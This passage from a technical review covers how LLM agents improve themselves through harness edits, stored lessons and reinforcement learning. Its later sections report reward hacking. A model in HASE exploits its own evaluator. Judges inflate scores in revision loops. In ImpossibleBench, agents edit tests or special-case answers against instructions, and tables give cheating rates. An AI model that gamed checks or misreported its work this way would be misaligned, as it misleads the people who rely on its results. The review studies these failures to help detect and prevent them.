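On two other benchmarks, pass rates also rose for all three models on both sets. The largest overall gain was on AppWorld, where GLM-5 went from 44.4% to 85.0%.

The loop uses the second set to decide which edits to keep, so it is not a true held-out test. An edit is more likely to be kept if the harness passes a few extra tasks by luck, and the set is small. The percentages in the table correspond to 21 tasks with two attempts each, so MiniMax's gain of 21 points is nine more passes out of 42. The rule also rejects any edit that lowers either score, which makes it less impressive that every harness improved on both sets.

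*Raven* (2026) reports a cleaner test, in which the system chose a harness on training tasks and then ran it on separate test tasks. With Qwen3.6-27B, scores rose on all seven benchmarks. The gain on SWE-bench Verified, measured on only 26 test tasks, did not meet the study's criterion for a reliable improvement.

Self-Harness also started from a deliberately minimal harness, which left a lot to fix. *Meta-Harness* (2026) uses an outside agent to search for better harness code. With Claude Opus 4.6, the harness it found passed 76.4% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, compared with 74.7% for a good hand-built harness, a difference of one or two tasks. Matching expert engineers automatically is useful, but developers who already have a mature harness are unlikely to see gains as large as those in the table.

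### Writing a lesson and using it

A higher score may reflect how well a model wrote the lessons or how well a model applied them. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by pairing different lesson-writing models with different agents on three benchmarks.

The choice of writer made little difference in absolute terms. Average gains from the best and worst of seven writers never differed by more than 3.1 points, and the ranking changed with the benchmark. On SkillsBench, which tests agents on procedures from many fields, the small Qwen3.5-9B was the best writer, with a gain of 3.8 points against 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. In one SkillsBench task, Opus had failed because it did not filter the data for a certain kind of event. Both models wrote nearly the same instructions, and Opus succeeded with either set.

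Lin and colleagues conclude that developers should spend their money on the agent rather than the writer. Scores after the update did depend mostly on the agent. But the phrase "surprisingly similar" overstates how alike the writers were, because the gains were so small that a writer adding 3.8 points improved scores more than twice as much as one adding 1.5.

How much an agent gained varied far more. The table shows the starting pass rate and the largest gain with any of three writers.

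| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% + 4.4 | 0.0% + 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% + 19.3 | 4.7% + 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% + 15.8 | 0.0% + 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% + 2.4 | 5.8% + 15.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% + 2.6 | 25.6% + 5.8 |

The researchers summarise this as middling models gaining most. That fits the software benchmark well and SkillsBench only loosely, since Qwen3-235B gained least there.

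Their explanation for the weak models is more convincing than the overall pattern. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B opened a stored procedure in only 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus. When it did open one, it followed the guidance 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus. Qwen3-235B opened procedures as often as Opus but followed them only 35% of the time. Weaker models also followed the guidance less closely as a task went on. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B's adherence fell from 0.52 just after loading a procedure to 0.13 at the end of the task, while Opus's fell from 0.89 to 0.80.

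### Meeting each task once

Many deployed agents can't practise, because they get only one attempt at actions such as sending an email or moving money, and the next task may be quite different. Yusen Hu studied this setting in a Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026).

Hu first tested whether the part of ACE that writes lessons could learn to write better ones if it had a memory that lasted from task to task. This memory started empty in one version and came from earlier practice with retries in another. Neither version reliably beat ordinary ACE on AppWorld. With a smaller model, the extra memory led to a much larger playbook and worse results, perhaps because nobody pruned it.

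Hu then tested ordinary ACE on Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark that is harder and more varied than AppWorld, whose tasks share the same apps and interfaces. On Toolathlon, ACE did not consistently outperform agents that learned nothing. The lessons may have been relevant to too few later tasks, but the experiment could not establish the cause.

Hu built an automated procedure to find out what could be learned from the failures. It traces each one through the agent's actions and the benchmark's own files. The procedure audited 74 tasks that agents often failed. All 74 had problems in the benchmark itself, but the evidence also supported a mistake by the agent in only 35. A lesson about what the agent did wrong would have had no demonstrated basis in the other 39. These were the most suspicious tasks, so the result does not estimate how much of Toolathlon is faulty.

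### Wrong lessons that come back

A bad lesson can do more harm than a bad revision of one answer, because it can spoil every task that retrieves it. *Hippo* (2026) describes a case from GitLab, a site for hosting code. The task was to list the repositories with more than 100 stars to which the user had contributed, and the correct answer was "N/A" because there were none. The model that wrote the lesson had access to this answer and advised returning "N/A" if no repository exceeded the threshold.

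The advice was correct as worded, but it omitted how to find out. It was retrieved for three related tasks, and the agent answered "N/A" in all eight attempts at each, although matching repositories existed. In a later version, the lesson-writer could not see the answer and the system ignored lucky successes. The new lesson was to open the user's projects, sort them by stars and check the counts, and the agent then succeeded in every attempt at the same three tasks. Because both changes were made together, the case doesn't show which one mattered.

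Lessons can go wrong in other ways too:

- **The lesson repeats the mistake.** In an example from *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), an airline's rules forbid paying for a change with travel certificates. The agent tries it, the system refuses, and the agent concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order. Its stored advice is to reorder them and try the certificates again.
- **The lesson is too broad.** *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that free-form lessons often helped on similar tasks but did harm on tasks just outside their proper scope. Vague lessons did more harm than specific ones, and the errors accumulated as the agent added more.
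- **The search finds the wrong lesson.** In a case from *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), an agent had to check the statistics in a research paper. It retrieved a successful run on the same paper that had compared its methods with its code. The agent then skipped much of the arithmetic and scored 0.333.
- **The world has changed.** *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models on tasks where the correct way to call a tool had changed since an earlier task. Agents that had done the earlier task themselves succeeded 46% of the time.

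*Experience Rot* also explains why experiments may miss this last problem. Researchers often give agents a tidy, hand-written history instead of real experience. When that history included a step that read the result back to check it, agents copied the step and succeeded 88% of the time. When the history lacked that step, they succeeded 58% of the time.

Chance affects the lessons as well. *Lessons from Luck* (Ye et al., 2026) found that two memory methods gave quite different results when the runs were repeated or the tasks shuffled. A gain of a few points from a single pass through a benchmark is therefore weak evidence for any of these methods.

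### Filters, deletion and held-out gates

The simplest protection is to store less. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) compared ways of choosing which runs a driving agent should keep as examples. When the agent kept every run or filtered only loosely, it fell further and further behind a version whose memory contained no errors. With strict filtering, it improved more slowly at first because its memory grew slowly, but it overtook the error-free version after about 2,000 runs.

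This seems to conflict with ReasoningBank's tolerance of a judge that is wrong about a quarter of the time. The contents of the memory may explain the difference. The driving agent imitated whole stored runs, errors included, whereas ReasoningBank stores general strategies and warnings that an agent can ignore. Nobody has tested both kinds of memory with the same judge and the same tasks.

A filter can also use a more independent reviewer. *Beyond Self-Reflection* proposes that different agents attempt the task, a third party write the lesson, and reviewers approve it unanimously before it enters the memory. This addresses the travel-certificate case because the agent that made the mistake no longer explains it. The earlier results on judge models suggest choosing reviewers that make different mistakes.

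Deleting a bad lesson later is harder than keeping it out. Suppose the "N/A" advice has already shaped three runs, and the harness has stored those runs or written new lessons from them. Removing the original entry leaves those runs and lessons in place. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how stored errors lead to new ones in this way. The harness can remove the later entries too, but only if it records which entries each run used. ACE's counts of harmful uses provide some of this information, although they rely on the generator identifying entries that misled it.

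The strictest protection is to test each lesson before keeping it. *When Should Agents Remember?* tests a new lesson on three kinds of case: those it should help, those just outside its scope, and older tasks the agent could already do. The "N/A" lesson would fail on the second kind if the cases included a user with popular repositories. Self-Harness and GEPA use similar tests to decide whether to keep their edits.

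Such gates require many runs, as GEPA's validation budget shows, and each reuse of the same test cases makes them less independent. The gates also require tasks that the agent can safely repeat. The agents in Hu's setting, which get one attempt with lasting consequences, would first need a simulator or a set of recorded cases, and those may not resemble the next real task.

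## Experiments on learning through changes to the weights

A written lesson helps only if the agent opens it and follows it, and Lin and colleagues found that weaker models often do neither. Training can instead build the lesson into the model's weights, so that it doesn't have to be in the prompt for later tasks. Most experiments do this with one of two update rules.

### Keeping the answers that pass

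The simpler rule trains a model on its own successful answers. *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, is the best-known early version. It needs a large set of questions with known answers, but no worked solutions. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes the loop in four steps:

1. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes out its reasoning and an answer to each question.
2. The loop keeps only the reasoning that led to a right answer.
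3. For each question it got wrong, the model receives the right answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it.
4. Training on everything kept produces a new model, and the loop starts again.

In the original method, step 4 always starts training again from the first model. Some later variants continue from the previous round's model, according to *AdaSTaR* (2025). The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that STaR's gains were comparable to those from fine-tuning a model 30 times larger.

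The method needs a model that already gets some answers right. It failed with GPT-2 even on arithmetic. The filter checks only the final answer, so lucky guesses pass. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses is right half the time, and the loop then trains it on any faulty reasoning that came before those correct guesses. A variant called V-STaR also uses the wrong answers, which STaR discards. It trains a second model to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that model picks the best of several answers. The survey reports that this raised accuracy on code and mathematics by 4% to 17%.

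### Reinforcement learning on checked answers

Reinforcement learning also uses the wrong answers, by making them less likely. The reward usually comes from an answer key or unit tests, although Cursor, a coding tool, also trains on its users' responses. The most common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It draws a group of answers to one question, checks them all, and compares each with the rest of the group:

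advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets two answers right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. Training raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If only one answer in eight is right, its advantage is about +2.65, so training reinforces a right answer more strongly when right answers are rare.

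If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will get all eight wrong in 92% of cases. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) lists this as one of two basic limitations of the method. The other is that every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a sound first step in a failed solution is penalised as much as the mistake that follows it.

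### Training a model to revise

Earlier sections showed that models prompted to revise their answers often break about as many as they fix. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could change that. Its method, SCoRe, trains one model to answer a problem and then revise the answer without being told whether its first answer was right.

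They first tried fine-tuning, using Gemini 1.5 Flash's attempts at competition mathematics. The table gives results in percent on 500 test problems. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

| Training data or method | First answer | Revised answer | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| The model's successful revisions (as in STaR) | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
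| The same, plus answers that were right both times | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus answers that were right both times | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Fine-tuning failed for two reasons. The models learned to make few changes to their answers, and none in the fifth row. They were also trained on the original model's mistakes, but made different ones after training. In a coding experiment, a model trained on pairs of wrong and right programs repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of faulty programs, up from 47.3% before training. But when it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

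Reinforcement learning solves the second problem, because the model practises on its current mistakes. It does not solve the first, since a model can earn just as much reward by giving the best first answer it can and then repeating it. SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first, only the revised answer earns a reward, and a strong KL penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model can then earn more only by revising better. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus:

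bonus = α × (reward for the revised answer − reward for the first answer)

The multiplier α is ideally above 1, so correcting a wrong answer earns a large bonus and changing a right answer to a wrong one incurs a large penalty. This can reward deliberate mistakes. With α = 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 in total, while two right answers earn only 2. The mathematics results show no sign of this, since first answers became more accurate.

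Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe changed the effect of self-correction on accuracy from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, nearly all (14.4 points) came from breaking fewer right answers. The corruption rate, as defined earlier, fell from 30% to 2.3%, while the correction rate rose only from 9.7% to 14.5%. If these rates stayed constant over repeated revisions, the long-run limit on accuracy would rise from 24% to 86%, but the researchers trained the model for only one revision.

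With 32 answers per problem, revision also improved accuracy more than resampling did. A majority vote over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4%, while drawing 16 answers and revising each once raised it by 10.5%. The value of each stage is less certain. Skipping the first stage lowered final accuracy to 61.4% and dropping the bonus lowered it to 62.6%, differences of only 15 and 9 problems.

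Most later systems learn to revise their work with some form of checking, such as the Lean error messages used by the trained provers mentioned earlier. DeepSeekMath-V2, described below, learns to grade its own proofs.

### Rewards from the model's own answers

SCoRe and GRPO need correct answers or tests for training. A self-rewarding model instead scores its own answers and trains on those scores. But models judge their own work leniently. In the DeepSeekMath-V2 experiments, a model that had to write a proof and assess it in one response tended to call the proof correct, even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. Song and colleagues' filtering loop, described in the theory section, stopped improving within two or three rounds.

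A majority vote is a simpler source of reward. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning, 2025), the model answers each question many times, each answer that matches the most common one receives a reward, and GRPO trains the model on these rewards. This needs no labels, so the model can train on the questions it has to answer.

If a model gets a question right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all different, the vote is nearly always right. Training can then raise the accuracy of single answers far above 40%, which is a form of sharpening. But if 40% of answers are right and 50% share one mistake, the vote is usually wrong and training makes the right answer less likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

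In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) followed this process over long training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, with 32 answers per problem, and tested it on three held-out competitions. At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. On two of the sets, its peak accuracy matched that of a model trained with real answers.

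On the third and hardest set, with 17,398 problems, accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 steps, reached 75% of what training with real answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed. As it collapsed, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This gets the maximum reward because 32 identical answers always agree with their own majority. A similar collapse occurred on one of the easier sets after more than two passes through the data.

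Accuracy didn't collapse when the model trained on a small test set, such as the 30 problems from one competition. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the model soon settles on one answer to each problem. All the answers in a group then agree and every advantage is zero, so training stops changing the model. With thousands of new problems, training keeps rewarding agreement until the easiest way to agree is to give the same answer to every problem.

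They tested three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test, so real answers to 1% of the training problems were enough to find a good stopping point.
- **Fixed labels.** Taking the majority answers from the original model, and never updating them, kept training stable with similar accuracy. A universal answer no longer earns anything, because the labels don't follow the model.
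- **Easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of the hard set prevented the collapse for three passes through the data. Choosing the problems on which the model's answers agreed most worked, and this requires no real answers.

Only the first remedy adds information about which answers are right. Fixed labels prevent the universal answer but keep every mistake in the original vote. All of these results come from one model that already specialised in mathematics.

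The reward affects which abilities a collapse damages. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared majority voting with rewards for the model's own certainty. After a collapse on mathematics, models trained for certainty also got worse at code and general knowledge. Models trained on majority votes did about as well on those tasks as before, perhaps because they had mainly learned to put a consistent wrong answer in the answer box.

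Several groups have since tried to protect right answers that lose the vote. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how dominant the leading answer to each problem is and how often the lead changes, and intervenes before a wrong answer takes over. Another approach is to reward variety, but *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that a variety reward that treats all answers alike never changes their order. Such a reward can keep a right answer from disappearing, but it can't move that answer ahead of a more popular wrong one. Changing the order requires an outside signal, such as the tool checks in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

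### Training the evaluator with the generator

Checking the final answer is not enough to judge a mathematical proof, because the reasoning itself must be correct. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained three abilities together: writing proofs, grading them, and checking the grades.

1. **The verifier.** Mathematicians graded a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and predicts the grade. Its reward is 1 minus the distance between its grade and the expert's.
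2. **The check on the verifier.** A verifier can give a flawed proof the right grade while inventing the faults. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier, which judges whether the listed faults exist and justify the grade. Its score multiplies the verifier's reward.
3. **The generator.** This model writes a proof followed by its own assessment. The proof's grade counts for 76% of the reward and the quality of the assessment for 24%.

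The weights in step 3 make honesty pay, though less than a better proof does. These are the rewards when the meta-verifier finds no fault with the assessment itself:

| Proof | Generator's grade for it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
| Minor errors | Minor errors | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | Complete | 0.50 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Complete | 0 |

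As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so the verifier needs new training examples. The researchers also automated the grading of these examples. The verifier examines each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviews every fault it reports. If enough reviews confirm the lowest grade, the proof gets that grade. If the reviews confirm none of the reported faults, it gets a 1. The researchers send the remaining proofs to experts or discard them. This works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one.

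In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human graders entirely. Such a loop fits the definition in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), which rules out continuing human supervision but allows separate models as evaluators. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic grades agreed well with experts' judgements, but do not give a figure for the agreement.

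In a test of revision, the generator worked on 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It made 32 separate starts on each problem and revised each proof up to seven times, stopping when it gave the proof full marks. The average quality of the final proofs rose substantially as the limit on revisions increased, and the proofs the generator rated highest were much better than average. However, the final verifier judged the proofs, and it came from the same line of verifiers that had supplied the training rewards. The generator may partly have learned to write proofs that such verifiers overrate.

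Human grading of proofs from a larger search provides stronger evidence. The search started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 assessments of each proof. In each of up to 16 rounds, the model paired each of the 64 highest-rated proofs with eight assessments and wrote a revision for every pair. Experts then graded the highest-rated proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 assessments. On the other problems, the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

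These results show that a trained verifier can guide revision on problems with no mechanical check. It's unclear how much the revision itself contributed, because it wasn't compared with an equal number of proofs written from scratch, and 16 rounds can produce more than 8,000 revisions per problem.

### Joining weight updates to written lessons

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, combined GRPO with the kind of memory described in the previous section. After each attempt at a task, the agent writes a lesson and estimates how much of the task it completed, from 0 to 1. The lesson goes into a memory. The estimate can earn a bonus:

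bonus = estimated progress − best average success rate so far on this task (or 0 if this is negative)

Suppose an agent in a simulated shop has never bought the right item, and all eight of its latest attempts fail. With ordinary GRPO, the agent learns nothing from them. If the agent estimates that one attempt got 60% of the way, because it found the right product but chose the wrong colour, that attempt gets a bonus of 0.6 and a positive advantage. Once the agent succeeds in 70% of attempts on the task, the same partial progress gets no bonus.

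The agent uses lessons from memory in only half of its training attempts, so it also learns to work without them. The table shows success rates on WebShop, the simulated shop, for a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.9% |
| GRPO with discounted rewards | 74.7% |
| The same, with progress bonuses | 79.7% |
| The same, with lessons | 78.6% |
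| Both, with an untrained reflection step | 78.9% |
| Both, with a trained reflection step | 82.3% |

The paper's best result was 15.4 points higher than plain GRPO's. About half of that gain came from discounting, a change in how training adds up the rewards within an attempt, which is unrelated to lessons or reflection. Combining both kinds of feedback helped more than using either alone only when the agent's reflection step was also trained, with a reward for correctly judging whether the agent had succeeded. Without this training, the agent's judgements became less accurate as it got better at the tasks.

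Retrieving lessons from the most similar tasks lowered success from 74.7% to 70.1%. Lessons helped only when they were also selected for how useful they had been, with some chance of selecting rarely used ones.

When the researchers removed the memory after training, the best agent's success rate fell from 82.3% to 77.1%. Zhang and colleagues call such drops minor and conclude that the weights had largely absorbed the feedback. Their conclusion is mostly right, but the drop is a third of the agent's total gain over plain GRPO. Given three attempts, the agent succeeded 99.0% of the time with or without the memory, compared with 97.1% for plain GRPO, so the extra feedback mainly made first attempts more reliable on this benchmark. Gains on other benchmarks were sometimes larger. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, success rose from 11.2% with GRPO to 38.3%.

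### Letting a model edit its evaluator

In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) let a model repair errors in its own evaluator. Their system, HASE, trains Qwen3-8B to write solutions and to edit parts of its harness, including a local evaluator that supplies most of the rewards.

A model that can edit its own evaluator could make it more lenient. To prevent this, HASE uses a second evaluator that the model cannot change. At the end of each training phase, the system sends selected solutions to this second evaluator. If the two evaluators disagree on a solution, it becomes a test case. An edit earns a reward only for resolving these disagreements, and the system keeps the edit only if it resolves more of them without breaking cases that already worked.

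One task was to pack circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The researchers' first local evaluator did not check whether circles overlapped or extended beyond the square. The model exploited this and scored 35.46, while the outside evaluator gave the same solution 0. The first repair added both checks, and both evaluators then gave a score of 2.607. Later solutions relied on a tolerance that allowed tiny overlaps. A second repair tightened this tolerance, and the model reached 2.635983, equal to AlphaEvolve's result.

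In a second geometry task, the model had to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them was as large as possible. It first cheated by placing points outside the triangle. With its weights frozen, the system still repaired the evaluator, but the valid score levelled off at 0.0219. With training, the score reached 0.0361, so repairing the evaluator was not enough by itself to achieve the higher score.

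This design depends on the outside evaluator, which was perfect here. A developer could have used it from the start for packing circles, since a correct check takes a few lines of code. HASE would be more useful where the reliable verdict is slow or expensive, such as a laboratory test, and a local evaluator has to judge the work between verdicts. In practice, an outside evaluator would also make mistakes, and the system would then copy them into the local one. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on the cases seen so far doesn't guarantee agreement on later ones, as the second exploit showed.

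### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning on checked answers teaches a model anything new. The main evidence comes from pass-at-k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* answers is right.

Suppose a base model (the model before this training) solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves 60 of them 70% of the time and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 42 on average and the base model solves 5. With 128 attempts per problem, the trained model solves 60 and the base model solves nearly all 100. Training has made the model much better at solving problems in one attempt but has reduced the number it can solve with many attempts.

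Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder form of this pattern in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. Trained models did better when allowed a few attempts at each problem, but their base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes existing abilities more reliable without creating new ones, but they found that training on a stronger model's solutions can widen the range of problems a model can solve.

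The range might shrink because, under GRPO's formula, problems with no right answer in the group of sampled answers contribute nothing, while training on the others shifts probability towards solutions that already work.

One objection is that a model making hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem may get the right answer by luck. The researchers checked this by reading solutions to very hard school problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 it got right, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On harder competition problems, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, but this is too few problems to settle the question. The objection applies less to the code results, because guessing rarely produces a program that passes every test. In a 2026 reply, cited in *G3PO* (2026), Wen and colleagues argue that rewarding right answers implicitly encourages correct reasoning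 as well.

Another reply is that the limit comes from the choice of problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can give a model abilities the base model lacks if the problems progress from easier to harder. Some attempts then succeed at each stage, so the model gets a learning signal that it would not get from the hardest problems alone.

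*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) describes the question as still open. It tests competing explanations by intervening in a base model as it works on hard competition problems. According to its subtitle, training contributes "a few decisions the base model would not make". This middle position is plausible, since one different choice early in a solution can decide whether the rest succeeds, but the study examined only one trained model.

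Part of the dispute is about the word "ability". With enough attempts, a base model will produce any solution by chance, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, so the limit of its ability depends on how many attempts are allowed. If the pass-at-k test allows several thousand, training that raises a success rate from one in a thousand to one in two adds no new ability by that test, but most users would say it does. The 2025 results come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training, so they are weak evidence of what longer training of larger models can do.

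A developer who can check hundreds of answers with a reliable tool such as Lean may benefit more from the base model's wider range than from the trained model's reliability. If the user sees only one answer, the trained model is the better choice.

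## Experiments on drift from the goal to the score

A loop can drift from the goal wherever it keeps its changes, whether in the answer under revision, the code that has to pass the tests, the stored lessons or the weights. Single cases have already come up, such as the compiler that was a lookup table and the model that learned to give almost every mathematics problem the same answer. Controlled experiments can also show how often drift happens and what makes it more or less common.

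### Essays that please the judge

In 2024, Alexander Pan's group had a model repeatedly rewrite tweets to attract more engagement from simulated readers. The tweets became more toxic, but the score did not measure toxicity. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, a different group, Pan, He and colleagues (2024), tested whether revision can raise a score without improving the quality it stands for.

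In the experiment, GPT-3.5 edited 23 human-written college application essays. In each of five rounds, it acted as a judge, scoring the essay from 1 to 10 and suggesting improvements, and then as an author, rewriting the essay under a different prompt. The judge, the author and the human graders all used the same rubric, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style. Three human graders scored each version, and no grader saw two versions from the same run.

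The judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed well above the graders', and in the last round the graders' scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar. But when GPT-3.5 scored each essay without the conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so something about taking part in the loop had inflated them.

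The researchers also varied whether the author and the judge could see one earlier round or three. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the graders', and more so with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of a model with the same context are susceptible to the same shortcuts. This is plausible, but with only 23 essays in each setting, the experiment could have missed a real gap. The result for essays scored on their own is more useful to a developer, who can easily run the final assessment in a fresh conversation.

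With GPT-4 in both roles, the judge's scores were still too high, but the graders' scores also rose in the later rounds.

### Errors that become more convincing

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found a much larger gap with newer models, in a loop that trains the generator instead of revising a text. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without an answer key. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The model had to answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three points and the gap hardly changed.

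Judges not used in the training also accepted the trained model's wrong answers more often. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of three model families, all of which must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

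Training directly against the panel did not help either, because the judges shared many of their mistakes.

Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging did work. It then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, even though the answer it was judging was still in view. When the prompt told it to recompute the answer as part of its check, it still accepted 71.9%. With the commit-first check as the reward, the judge accepted no wrong answers at any point in training.

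This remedy works only when a question has one right answer and the judge can find it, so it would be of little use for grading essays. Zhou's judge could solve about 93% of the problems that the generator got wrong, presumably because it had room to reason. The generator's low accuracy also made the gap unusually large, since a judge can wrongly accept an answer only if the answer is wrong. When the generator could reason, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap was only 8.6 points.

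Drift of this kind can also happen in a prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser whose judge gave high marks to explanations containing certain terms. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with a standard passage full of those terms, which raised the score but added nothing to the explanations. Judges also need held-out tests, as generators do. In the same paper, developers tuned the judge on 15 code directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

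### Tests that contradict the task

Researchers often can't tell whether an agent passed a test honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed this doubt by making the tests contradict the task. For the median function, this could mean adding a test that expects 3 for the list [4, 1, 3, 2], alongside the one that expects 2.5. No honest function can pass both tests, so an agent that passes them must have cheated.

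The benchmark's tasks are 103 hard programming puzzles and 349 real bugs in large software projects. Each task comes in two versions. One changes a single expected value in the tests, and the other adds a test that conflicts with an existing one. The agents could read and edit the tests and resubmit after a failure. Their instructions were to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

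GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the software bugs with conflicting tests, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and OpenAI's o3 on 49%. When the tests instead had a single changed value, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the bugs but only 2.9% of the puzzles. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including special-casing.

These rates do not apply to everyday work, where an honest solution usually exists. They show how agents behave when honest work cannot raise the score, and the benchmark is most useful for comparing conditions:

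- **Instructions.** On the puzzles with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. For o3, the rate fell from more than 85% to 33%. On the software bugs, wording mattered much less. A looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.
- **Access to the tests.** Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Read-only tests avoided this loss and worked well against Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing. They did not stop special-casing.
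- **A way out.** When agents could flag a faulty task for a person and stop, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.
- **Repeated feedback.** Letting agents resubmit after a failed test raised the average pass rate on the original bugs from 80% to 83%. It also raised cheating on the conflicting versions from 33% to 38%.

In the last comparison, which isolates the effect of the loop, more rounds of feedback led to more passes without cheating on the solvable tasks and more cheating on the impossible ones.

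Anthropic has run similar tests on later models. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the company's model card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates of cheating on impossible tasks:

| Model | Coding | Coding, told not to cheat | Computer use | Computer use, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

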